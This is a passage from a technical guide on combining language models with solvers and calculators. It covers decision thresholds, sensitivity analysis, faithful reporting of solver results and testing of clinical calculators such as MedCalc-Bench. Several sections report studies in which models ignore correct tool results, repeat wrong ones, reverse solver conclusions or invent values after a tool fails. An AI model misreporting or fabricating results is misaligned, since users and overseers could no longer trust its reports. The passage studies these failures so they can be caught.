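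*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the loss from wrong probabilities from the loss from misapplying the payoffs. Models were given tables of past cases from which they could work out the right probability. When GPT-5.5 was given the probabilities and only had to choose, it took the right action 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning, and reliably with medium reasoning. With reasoning on, the strongest models made no mistakes on the simplest tables. On harder tables, most of their loss came from wrong probabilities. Some of that loss may come from the test itself, because the tables allowed more than one reasonable rule for estimating the probability, and the loss fell when Sun and colleagues scored the answers by a different rule.

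Multiplying probabilities by payoffs is therefore a small part of the problem for a current reasoning model. It is still sensible to leave the multiplication to ordinary code, but this will improve the decision only a little if the estimated probabilities and payoffs stay the same.

Some systems also structure the estimation. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, describe an early example with four steps:

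1. The model lists the unknown factors that matter, such as next year's weather or demand for a crop.
2. It rates how likely each value of each factor is, in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and code turns the words into probabilities.
3. It ranks combinations of an action and a possible future, and a statistical method converts the rankings into utilities, which are numbers for how much the user values each outcome.
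4. Code computes the expected utility of each action and picks the highest.

They tested it on choosing which fruit to plant and which share to buy. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later ran the same problems with a newer model and its own method, in which the model scores each option's attributes and the option with the highest total is chosen.

| Model and method | Fruit | Shares |
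|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answer | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4, DeLLMa | 70.0% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 50.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o, DeLLMa | 27.5% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o, DecisionFlow | 76.7% | 64.7% |

DeLLMa more than doubled GPT-4's score but lowered GPT-4o's average from 38.8%, when it answered directly, to 30.8%. Another version of DeLLMa reached 35.4%. The probabilities may not have mattered much even for GPT-4. When Liu and colleagues made every value of every factor equally likely, DeLLMa's score on the fruit problems fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%. Most of GPT-4's gain probably came from making the model compare specific futures.

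These tests are also narrower than they look, because each set of 120 problems consists of every combination of two or more from the same seven fruits or seven shares, in a single year or month. Knowing only which of the seven did best is enough to get 63 of the 120 right, or 52.5%. The tests also count an answer as correct only if it turned out best, so a sensible choice that had bad luck counts as an error.

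More structure isn't always better. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for a one-sentence explanation made most models' choices more rational, but asking for a full mathematical explanation often gave worse results than the short one. *PlanU* (2025) reports that DeLLMa's advantage on short planning tasks disappeared as the number of steps grew, because errors in the estimates accumulated. On this evidence, explicit calculation clearly helps weaker models and those answering without reasoning. Before adding it to a strong reasoning model, a builder should compare its results with the model's direct answers.

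### Whose payoffs, and which harms

As in routing, the probability threshold for acting depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a clinic should refer every patient whose chance of an emergency is above 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, sent only 48% of emergency cases to hospital, along with about 10% of the others. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the service, to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They conclude that much of the original failure came from unstated priorities, not poor medical knowledge.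 But giving more weight to missed emergencies should, by itself, have increased unnecessary referrals too, so the model's default choices were probably also inconsistent. Yamin and colleagues could not test the service itself because it was no longer available.

The unstated priorities varied widely between models and reasoning settings. They can't be inferred from a single decision because, as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) explains, different payoffs can produce the same choice under different probabilities. A model that doesn't refer a patient may have put the chance of an emergency at 5% and treated missing one as ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, or put the chance at 40% and treated the two errors as equally bad.

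A remote clinic, a crowded hospital and a worried parent could reasonably choose different ratios for the same patient, so someone has to decide whose preferences count. The model can explain the options, but the person or institution responsible for the result should set the ratio, and code can then apply it. When Yamin and colleagues stated the ratio in the prompt, the Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough.

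Money isn't always the right payoff. The 55% bet earns an average of 10 cents on each dollar staked, so a solver told to maximise expected money will stake everything every time. After ten such bets, an initial $1,000 has grown to an average of $2,594, but the chance of having anything left is about 1 in 400 (0.55¹⁰). Maximising log wealth avoids this, because losing everything counts as infinitely bad. The Kelly formula still allows large temporary losses, so a firm that would fail if its cash fell below $50,000 also needs that limit in the formulation.

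An objective can also omit a harm that nobody thought to count, such as the jobs lost when a company closes a depot that employs half a village. Asking who would complain about the plan, and why, is a simple way to find such gaps before anyone acts on the plan.

Many people can't state their preferences as numbers, but they can usually compare outcomes. A clinic manager might accept 10 unnecessary referrals to avoid one missed emergency, but not 50. The threshold for referral then lies between 1 ÷ 51 and 1 ÷ 11, or about 2% and 9%. A patient with a 20% chance of an emergency should go to hospital whichever end of that range is right, so the manager doesn't have to be more exact. For a patient with a 5% chance, the decision depends on where in the range the threshold lies, so the manager would have to narrow it down.

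The solver can also show what a preference costs. For example, it can plan the haulage job with and without two large trucks in reserve, and the dispatcher can decide whether the reserve is worth the extra $200.

### Finding the input that reverses the choice

Suppose a delivery firm can hire a standby van for $300 a day. Without it, a breakdown costs about $2,000 in penalties. The model estimates a 20% chance of a breakdown, which makes the expected loss $400, so hiring the van seems worthwhile. Before acting, the system should record where each number came from, give it a plausible range, and find the value at which the choice would change.

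| Input | Value | Source | Plausible range | Choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the van | $300 | Written quote | Fixed | Above $400 |
| Penalties | $2,000 | Dispatcher's estimate | $1,600 to $2,500 | Below $1,500 |
| Chance of a breakdown | 20% | General model's estimate | 10% to 30% | Below 15% |

The system should ask about the chance of a breakdown, because that is the only estimate that can reverse the choice by itself. The dispatcher may be able to check the records. If vans broke down on 14 of the last 200 days, the rate is 7%, with a plausible range of about 4% to 11%. In that case, the firm shouldn't hire the van, and it saves an average of $160 a day by not doing so.

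The system should also vary the inputs together. A 20% chance of $1,600 in penalties gives an expected loss of $320, and an 18% chance of $2,000 gives $360, so the van is worth hiring in both cases. An 18% chance of $1,600 gives $288, and the van is not worth its price. For a larger problem, the system can run the solver on many combinations and record how often the recommended plan changes.

The source column matters because a guess looks the same as a measurement once it is in the solver. The column also exposes missing inputs, which small models often overlook. In the tests by Yamin and colleagues, half of the problems left out the cost of at least one kind of error. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11% to 43% of all the problems. Training raised this to at least 93% for five of the six models. The best overall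 system used one trained model to check for missing costs and another to make the decision. Ordinary code can do some of this checking by blocking the solver until every required field has a value and a source.

The range for a model's estimate should come from its past errors where possible. If events the model rated at 20% have happened between 10% and 30% of the time, the range to test is 10% to 30%. A clinic that has reviewed enough past cases can skip correcting each probability and instead choose the threshold that would have worked best on those cases. This works only while the model and the mix of patients stay much the same.

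The system should ask the person again when a plausible change in an input reverses the choice and the difference is large enough to justify interrupting them. If the chance of a breakdown is 14%, hiring the van loses only $20 a day, which may be less than the dispatcher's time is worth. If the chance is 10%, it loses $100 a day, and the question is clearly worth asking if the firm is about to sign a one-year contract.

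### When a rough judgement is better

A rough judgement is enough when every plausible value leads to the same choice. If a breakdown would cost $50,000, the van is worth hiring whenever the chance of a breakdown is above 0.6%, so the choice is the same whether the true chance is 7% or 20%.

Sometimes there is no good basis for a number, such as the chance that a new competitor will open next door. A model will readily answer "17%", but if 3% and 50% are equally defensible, an expected value based on 17% is falsely precise. The system should instead describe what would have to be true for each option to be best, and leave the judgement to a person.

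For such cases, Ben-Haim instead proposes choosing the option that can tolerate the largest error and still meet a minimum requirement. Suppose each depot site has to save at least $100,000. Site A's estimate is $50,000 above that, or 1.25 times its typical error, while site B's is $30,000 above, or three times its typical error, so B is the safer choice. If the firm needs savings of $140,000, only A's estimate reaches that level, so the method still depends on someone setting a sensible minimum. But a manager can often say what the firm needs more easily than how likely each outcome is.

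## Getting the solver's result to the user unchanged

A hybrid system with a correct formulation and good inputs can still go wrong at the reporting step, where the solver's output becomes the answer or action the user receives. The general model usually writes the report and can get it wrong in several ways, even when the solver's calculation is correct.

The haulage firm's cheapest plan for 200 tonnes is six large trucks and ten small ones, for $9,400. The model might cut the small trucks to eight because ten seems too many, which would leave 16 tonnes behind. It might round the cost to "about $9,000", so that the firm quotes $400 too little. If the solver works in thousands of dollars, the model might report its 9.4 as $9.40 a tonne, when the true figure is $47. It might leave out the condition that all six large trucks are available. Without one of them, the plan carries only 180 tonnes.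 Or it might add "so accept the job", although the solver only minimised the cost and had no information about what the customer would pay.

### Correct results that the model ignores

How often a model disregards a correct result depends heavily on the model and the task. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool, in fields such as finance and medicine. The tool always returned a different value from the one a model would probably remember, so the answer showed which value the model had used. Seventeen of the models called the tool and then ignored its value on between 0.7% and 5.5% of questions. Llama-3.1-70B did so on 11% and Llama-3.1-8B on 30%. Some of these cases may have been reasonable doubt, since the test's values deliberately contradicted what the models had learned.

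Conflicts between a model's reasoning and the output of its code are more common in long mathematical problems. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied small open models that write and run code while they reason. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained such a conflict, and in more than half of these conflicts the model followed its reasoning. For every model and problem set they analysed, at least 15% of the wrong answers came from ignoring a correct result. In one example the code returned the right answer, 17, but the model answered 18, the result of its own reasoning. For a model that solves 60% of its problems, 15% of the errors would be 6% of all its answers.

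Telling the model always to believe the tool doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may have written the wrong code. Xu, Ji and colleagues therefore measured how confident the model had been while writing it. They told the model to accept the result if its confidence had been high, and to reconsider otherwise. Average scores rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. An older test shows why it helps to give the model some discretion. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026) found that GPT-4o gave different answers with and without tools on 14.1% of questions. In these conflicts, the answer with tools was right about half of the time, the answer without them was right about a fifth of the time, and both were wrong in the rest.

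### Wrong results that the model passes on

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured the opposite failure. They gave 14 models 300 calculations and a tool that ran code, then multiplied or divided the tool's output by a factor of up to two and reversed its sign half the time. On average, the models passed on the wrong number in 35.5% of cases. The rate was almost as high, at 33.5%, for calculations they had solved correctly without the tool. The rate ranged from 4.9% for Muse-Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano.

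The six models in a follow-up test gave the right answer 99.8% of the time when the tool worked properly. For simple calculations, then, accepting a wrong result is a much bigger problem than ignoring a correct one.

When either of two Qwen models repeated a tool's wrong number, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in at least 88% of runs and contained the correct value in at least 64%. But across the code and web-search tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a tool's error included a warning to the user. Instructing the six models to check conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the rate at which they repeated wrong numbers from 40.2% to 30.4%, without reducing accuracy when the tool was right.

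Training a model to resist wrong tool results can make it reject correct ones. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) tested small models in *MemToC* on factual questions where the model and the tool disagreed. The four models trained to follow instructions kept their own correct answer when the tool was wrong in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases, and followed the tool when it was correct in 86% to 93%. Further training largely taught Mistral-7B to distrust the tool, raising the first figure from 10.9% to 53.4% but lowering the second from 86.0% to 57.9%.

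Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, found that plausible wrong outputs lowered the success of data-analysis agents by 26 to 39 percentage points. Retrying helped when the tool made the error only once, but when the error persisted, agents sometimes adopted the wrong answer even after checking. According to *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), persistently misleading output can leave an agent worse off than no output.

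If the formulation is wrong, the model is in much the same position, because the solver gives it a plausible number for the wrong problem. These tests suggest that the model often won't notice the mistake when it reads the result, and may not mention it if it does. But once the formulation has passed its own checks, there is little reason to let the model overrule the result.

### Reporting a verified yes or no

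In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) studied the reporting step by itself. A logic solver decided whether any combination of true and false values could satisfy a formula with eight or ten variables. A separate program then verified each answer by testing the solver's solution or, if there was none, trying every combination (at most 1,024). Five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters received the verified result and only had to report it and state the conclusion.

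When the context contained no misleading text, nearly all the reports matched the solver's result. Four of the models made no mistakes, and Llama-3.1-8B reversed the conclusion in 4 of 240 cases. Misleading text often led models to reverse the conclusion, and warnings made this less frequent but did not prevent it. The models were small and the yes-or-no logic problems were artificial, so the error rates are a poor guide to how a leading model would report a delivery plan.

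The study's central result is a proof that a check can catch every reversed conclusion only if it compares the final conclusion with the solver's result. The proof doesn't depend on the models. For example, the solver values the $50 poker call with a 30% chance of winning at +$10, so the check must confirm that the final conclusion is to call.

| Report | Does it repeat the result correctly? | Does its conclusion follow from the result it gives? | Does its conclusion match the solver's result? |
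|---|---|---|---|
| "The call gains $10 on average, so call." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The call gains $10 on average, but you will probably lose, so fold." | Yes | No | No |
| "The call loses $10 on average, so fold." | No | Yes | No |

A check that looks only for the correct figure passes the second report. A check that looks only for consistency within the report passes the third. Comparing the conclusion with the solver's result catches both. (Running both of the weaker checks together would also work, because they then make the same comparison in two stages.)

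The second report is realistic. In Huang and Deng's tests, 57% of the reversed reports repeated the solver's result correctly, and in the ToolPoker study GPT-4o sometimes acted against its own reasoning. A person skimming the report for the right number would also miss the reversal.

### Letting code print the answer

To check a conclusion, a program has to work out the right one from the solver's result, so it could print the right one itself. Huang and Deng prove that a perfect check exists exactly when a program can always produce the right conclusion itself.

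Printing the solver's result is also easier than checking the model's report of it. The models in the study answered in a fixed two-line format, but an ordinary report might end with "I would lean towards calling unless your opponent is very cautious". A checking program would have to decide whether that means call or fold.

When the answer follows mechanically from the solver's result, ordinary code should print the answer and the language model should explain it. For the poker decision, the code should print "call" if the expected value of calling is above zero. If a game solver returns "call two times in three", the code should make the random draw and print the chosen action. For the haulage firm, the code should print the trucks and the cost from the latest solver run, with fixed units and rounding.

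This also prevents invented or outdated numbers. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored whether the figures in a model's optimization report matched what its code produced. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Max did well, but Kimi-K2.5 scored close to zero. A report that matches the code's output can still describe a bad plan. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only about 1.65 out of 5 for formulating the problems correctly.

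The model's explanation can still contradict the printed answer. As a safeguard, the model can write a placeholder wherever it needs a figure, and the code can fill it in. The code can also reject an explanation that contains any other number. Neither measure would catch a false claim without numbers, such as "small trucks are the cheaper option", so the printed answer should come first and the report should show which part the model wrote.

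Follow-up questions should also go to the solver. If the load grows from 200 tonnes to 201, the language model might add an eleventh small truck and report a cost of $9,800. The solver would find that five large trucks and 13 small ones can do the job for $9,700. *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) describes a system that can store a formulation separately from its data, so ordinary code can solve the problem again with new numbers and no language model.

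### When the result doesn't settle the decision

For some decisions, no rule links the solver's result to a single conclusion, so a program can't check the conclusion against the result. If the solver calculates that closing a depot that employs half a village would save $300,000 a year, one manager might close it and another might keep it open, even if both accept the figure.

The report should keep the calculation separate from the advice. Code prints the saving and the assumptions behind it. The model can list what the solver didn't consider, such as the effect on jobs or the cost of reopening the depot later, and a person decides. If the model makes a recommendation, it should identify which of its reasons don't come from the solver. Xie's system, for example, summarises the optimal plan and adds operational suggestions that the solver hasn't tested.

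Code can still block some conclusions, such as a recommended plan that breaks a constraint or a claimed saving larger than the solver has shown to be possible. For decisions that come up often, the responsible person can also set a rule in advance. A delivery firm might decide to hire a standby van whenever the expected loss it prevents exceeds its price by at least $50, and to ask the dispatcher if the difference is smaller. Code can then apply the rule on most days without involving the dispatcher.

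### Timeouts, impossible jobs and unproven plans

When a solver returns no answer, the model may make one up. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as account balances and stock levels, using a tool that always failed. When the tool reported an error, the model always said that it had no value. When the tool reported success but returned nothing usable, the model sometimes gave an unsupported value or, more rarely, a false reason for not giving one. It did so in 3.5% of cases where the output was cut short and 45.3% where the tool had blanked out the value.

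Overall, 14.1% of the answers were misleading in one of these ways. Requiring the model to begin with a line stating whether the tool had succeeded or failed cut the rate to 0.87%. These figures come from one older model, although three others also gave more unsupported answers when told to rely on the tool's output. For a solver, the simplest precaution is to have code translate every status into plain words before passing it to the model.

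| Solver's output | What it means | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No better plan exists for this formulation | Print the plan and its assumptions |
| Time limit reached, plan found | The plan is feasible, but a better one may exist | Print it as the best plan found, with the remaining gap, and offer a longer run |
| Time limit reached, no plan found | A plan may or may not exist | Say that there is no answer yet, then allow more time, simplify the problem or ask a person |
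| Plan from a method without a bound | The plan is feasible, but its distance from the best is unknown | Say so, and compare it with the plan already in use |
| Infeasible | No plan satisfies every constraint | Recheck the formulation; if it is right, name the constraints that conflict |
| Unbounded | The objective can improve without limit | Print no plan, and look for a missing constraint, a reversed objective or bad data |
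| Error or empty output | The solver failed | Say so, and give no number |

If the solver had stopped after two steps of the van-hire problem, the report should have included both the 3,900 parcels the plan carries and the limit of 4,100 that no plan can exceed. If the plan had been labelled optimal, the firm would not have known that waiting might produce a better one.

If the solver runs out of time before it finds a plan, the worst mistake the language model can make is to report that the job can't be done, because the firm may then turn away work it could have accepted. Logic solvers can also return "unknown", which the model should never report as "no".

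When a problem is infeasible, the user needs to know which constraints conflict. Many solvers can find an irreducible infeasible subsystem, which *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) defines as a set of constraints that no plan can satisfy, although a plan becomes possible if any one of them is removed. If the haulage firm can get only five small trucks, it can carry only 160 tonnes, so the 200-tonne load conflicts with the limits on the two kinds of truck. A budget of $12,000 wouldn't belong to the set, because the conflict exists without it. A problem can contain several such conflicts, so the system should solve it again after each change.

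The solver can also look for the smallest change that makes a plan possible. Gurobi and CPLEX can do this by letting a plan break constraints and adding a penalty for each violation (*Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models*, 2025). The haulage firm could carry 40 tonnes less, find two more large trucks or find five more small ones. Only the firm knows which is easiest, so the report should list all three for the dispatcher to choose from.

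ORPilot responds to every infeasible result by asking the model to revise its work. Xie argues that when the user's own requirements conflict, the system should instead name them and stop. *OptiChat* (2025) had already described a tool that isolates the conflicting constraints and explains them in ordinary language, although Xie writes that no language-model tool for optimization yet provides such explanations.

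### A report template

For the haulage job, a complete report could look like this:

| Part | Text | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Hire 6 large trucks and 10 small ones. Total cost: $9,400. | Code |
| Status | Optimal for the problem described here. | Code |
| Assumptions | The load is 200 tonnes. Large trucks carry 20 tonnes and cost $900; small ones carry 8 tonnes and cost $400. At most 6 large trucks are available. | Code |
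| Inputs that matter most | With only 5 large trucks available, the best plan is 4 large and 15 small, for $9,600. With a load of 201 tonnes, it is 5 large and 13 small, for $9,700. If small trucks cost less than $360, a different plan is cheaper. | Code, after running the solver again |
| Not considered | What the customer will pay, and whether enough drivers are available. | Model, checked by a person |
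| Explanation | Large trucks are cheaper per tonne, so the plan uses all of them. | Model |

The assumptions reported to the user should come from the data the solver used. If the language model rewrites them from the user's request, the report may list a limit that the formulation left out. When the list comes from the solver's data, a dispatcher who sees no limit on large trucks has a last chance to spot the omission before anyone books the trucks.

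## Testing the complete system, with clinical calculators as the example

Small errors in routing, formulation and reporting can add up, so a builder has to test the complete hybrid system. Clinical calculators are a good example because their formulas are public and their results affect treatment decisions, such as what dose of a drug to give or whether a patient needs a blood thinner. The system has to choose the right formula, find the patient's values in the notes, calculate, and state what the result means.

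### One kidney formula and one stroke score

The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women.

Age is in years, weight in kilograms, and creatinine, a waste product in the blood, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4. His clearance is (140 − 87) × 48 ÷ (72 × 1.4) = 25.2 millilitres per minute. If a drug's label halves the dose below 30, a common threshold, he should get half the usual dose.

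| Error | Clearance | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | Half |
| Age read as 78 instead of 87 | 29.5 | Half |
| Creatinine of 124 micromoles per litre entered as 124 mg/dL | 0.3 | Half, but the result is obviously absurd |
| Ideal weight for his height (59.6 kg) used instead of his actual weight | 31.3 | Full |
| Weight of 106 pounds entered as 106 kg | 55.7 | Full |

The last two errors double the dose, and the results don't look wrong. Even a calculator that adjusts the weight of obese patients in the usual way would return about 41 for the last one. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models gave inaccurate and inconsistent dosing advice for patients with kidney impairment.

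A missed finding can have the same effect in a points system. The CHA₂DS₂-VASc score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and a score of 2 or more is a reason to prescribe a blood thinner. A 60-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes scores 2, one point for each condition. If his hospital letter includes a high long-term blood sugar reading but not the word "diabetes", a system that looks only for the word will score him 1 and won't recommend a blood thinner.

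### MedCalc-Bench and its corrections

Much of the research uses *MedCalc-Bench*, a test set from Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024). Each case has a patient note and a question that names one of 55 calculators. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference, while a score from a points system must match exactly.

Many of the original reference answers were wrong, as in the optimization benchmarks. GPT-4 had extracted the patients' values from the notes, and scripts had calculated the answers from those values. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer without seeing the original. At least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the note. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed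 cases themselves. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10.

These errors made models look worse than they were. Four leading models of early 2026 scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower when Ye and colleagues graded them against the original answers than against the new ones. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) describes a separate review that removed 108 faulty cases.

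The benchmark's calculators had faults too. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found more than 20. In one score, a misspelt variable name gave every patient with liver disease zero points for the disease. The opioid calculator converted fentanyl patches to an equivalent dose of morphine using a factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4. It would count a patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour as about 3 mg of morphine a day instead of 60.

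Krohn-Grimberghe also gave the model GLM-4.6V each calculator's formula and rules along with the question. Its score rose from 51.9% to 81.5%, so remembering formulas accounted for much of the original difficulty. A hospital can supply the formulas, so it has no reason to test whether a model remembers them.

### Code interpreters and purpose-built calculators

With a code interpreter, the model still has to get the formula right each time. A purpose-built calculator already contains the formula, so the model only fills in the values.

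The clearest comparison is in *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (Goodell et al., 2025). According to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for a system based on Llama and from 64% to 4.8% for one based on GPT. The calculators did better than a code interpreter or retrieved reference texts. The review also covers AgentMD, a system in which a language model turned published research into more than 2,000 calculators.

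| Test | Model alone | With a code interpreter | With purpose-built calculators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodell and colleagues, Llama | 12% | Worse than calculators | 84% |
| Goodell and colleagues, GPT | 36% | Worse than calculators | 95.2% |
| RiskQA questions, GPT-4 alone and AgentMD | 40.9% | – | 87.7% |
| Original MedCalc-Bench, GPT-4 | 50.9% | 48.5% | – |
| Corrected MedCalc-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 69.5% | – | 86.7% |
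| Corrected MedCalc-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 86.2% | – |

The rows use different questions, so they can't be ranked against each other. Even within the GPT-4 row, only the model without code was given a worked example. The last two rows suggest that a strong model with a code interpreter can match a small model with purpose-built calculators. With 1,100 test cases, the half-point difference between them is well within the margin of error.

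The 86.7% comes from Zhong and colleagues' system. GPT-5.5 looks up the rules for each formula and writes a calculator, which the system tests on eight examples and repairs up to four times. A small fine-tuned model, Qwen3-8B, then extracts the values from each note, and the calculator returns the answer.

Of the 146 errors that remained, Zhong and colleagues attributed 80 to extraction and 66 to the calculators. In one extraction error, the model didn't infer high cholesterol from a patient's use of atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. In one calculator error, the code searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found the shorter word inside the longer one and used the wrong conversion. It returned 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of 6.03 mg. The eight test examples hadn't revealed the bug. *AgentMD* reports a similar weakness, since a checked sample of 100 of its calculators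 passed 91.6% of their tests.

Extraction can be 97.5% accurate and still cause many wrong answers. A calculator in this benchmark needs about six values on average. If each is right 97.5% of the time and the errors are independent, all six are right only 86% of the time. The actual loss of accuracy was smaller, partly because some wrong values don't change the answer.

### The substitution test

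The substitution test finds out which part of the system causes the errors by replacing one part at a time with a correct version. It uses the same cases in four runs:

1. The model works alone.
2. The full hybrid system works normally.
3. The hybrid system receives the correct inputs, so extraction can't fail.
4. The hybrid system receives the correct inputs and the correct calculator, leaving only the reporting step.

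Zhong and colleagues published results for the first three runs. The fourth should score 100%, because their system prints the calculator's output directly and the benchmark's own calculators should reproduce the benchmark's reference answers.

| Run | Correct out of 1,100 | Change from the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 764 | |
| Full hybrid system | 954 | +190, the net gain from delegation |
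| With correct inputs | 1,044 | +90, the loss from extraction |
| With correct inputs and calculator | 1,100 (expected) | +56, the loss from faulty calculators |

Here, better extraction could fix up to 90 more cases and better calculators another 56. These figures differ slightly from the counts of 80 and 66, perhaps because a value can match the reference but reach the calculator in a form it misreads. If a language model wrote the final report, any errors left in the fourth run would come from reporting or from wrong reference answers.

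The first difference is a net figure, because the hybrid system may get some cases wrong that the model alone gets right. The tester should count these new errors separately, since the expected-loss rule requires both the errors removed and those added.

The differences also depend on how good the other parts are. Zhong and colleagues tried calculators that GPT-5.5 had written from memory. These scored 74.5% with correct inputs and 73.3% with extracted ones, so extraction seemed to lower accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. With the better calculators, it lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. If a case fails at both steps, correcting only the inputs doesn't help, so bad calculators hide extraction errors. The test therefore needs repeating after each major repair.

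*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 30 invented patient notes, each in Portuguese and English. The models had to estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease with a formula called SCORE2 and put each patient in one of three risk categories. For the 20 patients to whom SCORE2 applied, the models' agreement with a panel of cardiologists ranged from 0.15 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When a spreadsheet calculated the risk from the values the models had extracted, agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model.

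The main weakness in this test was calculation, whereas most of the remaining errors in Zhong and colleagues' system came from extraction. The notes here were only 100 to 200 words long and stated most values outright, but the models had to recall the formula and the thresholds. The risk category a model chose also did not always match its own risk estimate. The two matched in only 37.5% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 85.7% for GPT-5, the most consistent model. Like other reports, this test suggests that it is safer for code to apply the thresholds.

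### Real hospital notes and unnamed calculators

In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three scores, using real documents from 255 patients at a German heart centre. The scores were CHA₂DS₂-VASc, the bleeding score HAS-BLED, and EuroSCORE II, which estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery. Two cardiologists worked out the reference answers independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

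| Method | Average agreement with the cardiologists |
|---|---|
| Treating doctors' recorded scores | 0.31 |
| Models alone | 0.32 |
| Models with retrieved medical literature, then a calculator | 0.39 |
| Models with expert extraction instructions, then a calculator | 0.78 |

The last two methods both calculated the final score in code, so most of the gap between them comes from extraction. The experts wrote instructions for each item, such as using the latest blood sugar reading to identify diabetes. Without them, models often gave a HAS-BLED point for any history of high blood pressure, although the score requires a systolic pressure above 160.

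The models could usually add up the simple scores themselves. But EuroSCORE II uses a more complicated formula, and for five of the six models, the reported total was consistent with the model's own inputs in at most 15.8% of cases. Even the best method had trouble with judgements such as how severely heart failure limited a patient's activities. The cardiologists also disagreed most often about those judgements, so some of the remaining errors may be on questions with no clear right answer.

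The comparison with doctors may favour the models, because the doctors' scores were recorded in busy clinics and some may have been copied from earlier visits. Doctors who calculated each score afresh might do much better.

Most of these tests also tell the system which calculator to use, but a doctor is more likely to ask about a patient's risk of stroke than to name a score. In *MedCalc-Pro*, by Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026), a hybrid system got 80.2% of the scores right when the question named a single calculator. When the question described only the clinical goal and needed several calculators, it got 59.5% right. By their count, choosing the wrong calculators accounted for 883 of the 1,120 errors when the question gave only the goal, but only 7 of 936 when it named the calculator. A substitution test for such a system needs another run in which the tester names the calculators but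 gives no other help.

*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made the task more realistic by having models search a database of patient records. It tested 23 models on 118 scenarios, and even strong ones such as Claude Opus 4.5 had trouble choosing calculators and retrieving data. The models also tended not to use tools for arithmetic.

### Weighting errors by harm

In the study by Ferreira Santos and colleagues, GPT-4.1 put 37 of 60 patient notes in the right risk category, and Gemini 2.5 Pro put 34. GPT-4.1 made slightly fewer errors overall but rated the risk too low more often, in 21 cases compared with 14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rated the risk too high in 2 cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 12.

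A patient whose risk is rated too low may miss preventive treatment. If an underestimate is five times as bad as an overestimate, GPT-4.1's 21 underestimates and 2 overestimates add up to 21 × 5 + 2 = 107, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 14 underestimates and 12 overestimates add up to 14 × 5 + 12 = 82. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lower total whenever an underestimate is more than about 1.4 times as bad as an overestimate. With only 30 patients, either comparison could easily be due to chance. A full weighting would also count an error of two categories more heavily than an error of one.

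Counting correct answers can also miss a change of treatment. If a patient's true clearance is 29.5 and the system returns 30.5, the answer counts as correct under MedCalc-Bench's 5% margin, but the patient gets twice the right dose. Conversely, the heart score in the atorvastatin case was 4 instead of 5, which counts as an error even though both scores mean moderate risk.

The test should therefore record each numerical answer and the treatment that follows from it. Clinicians should set the weights before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can choose weights to favour a particular system.

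### How many cases are enough

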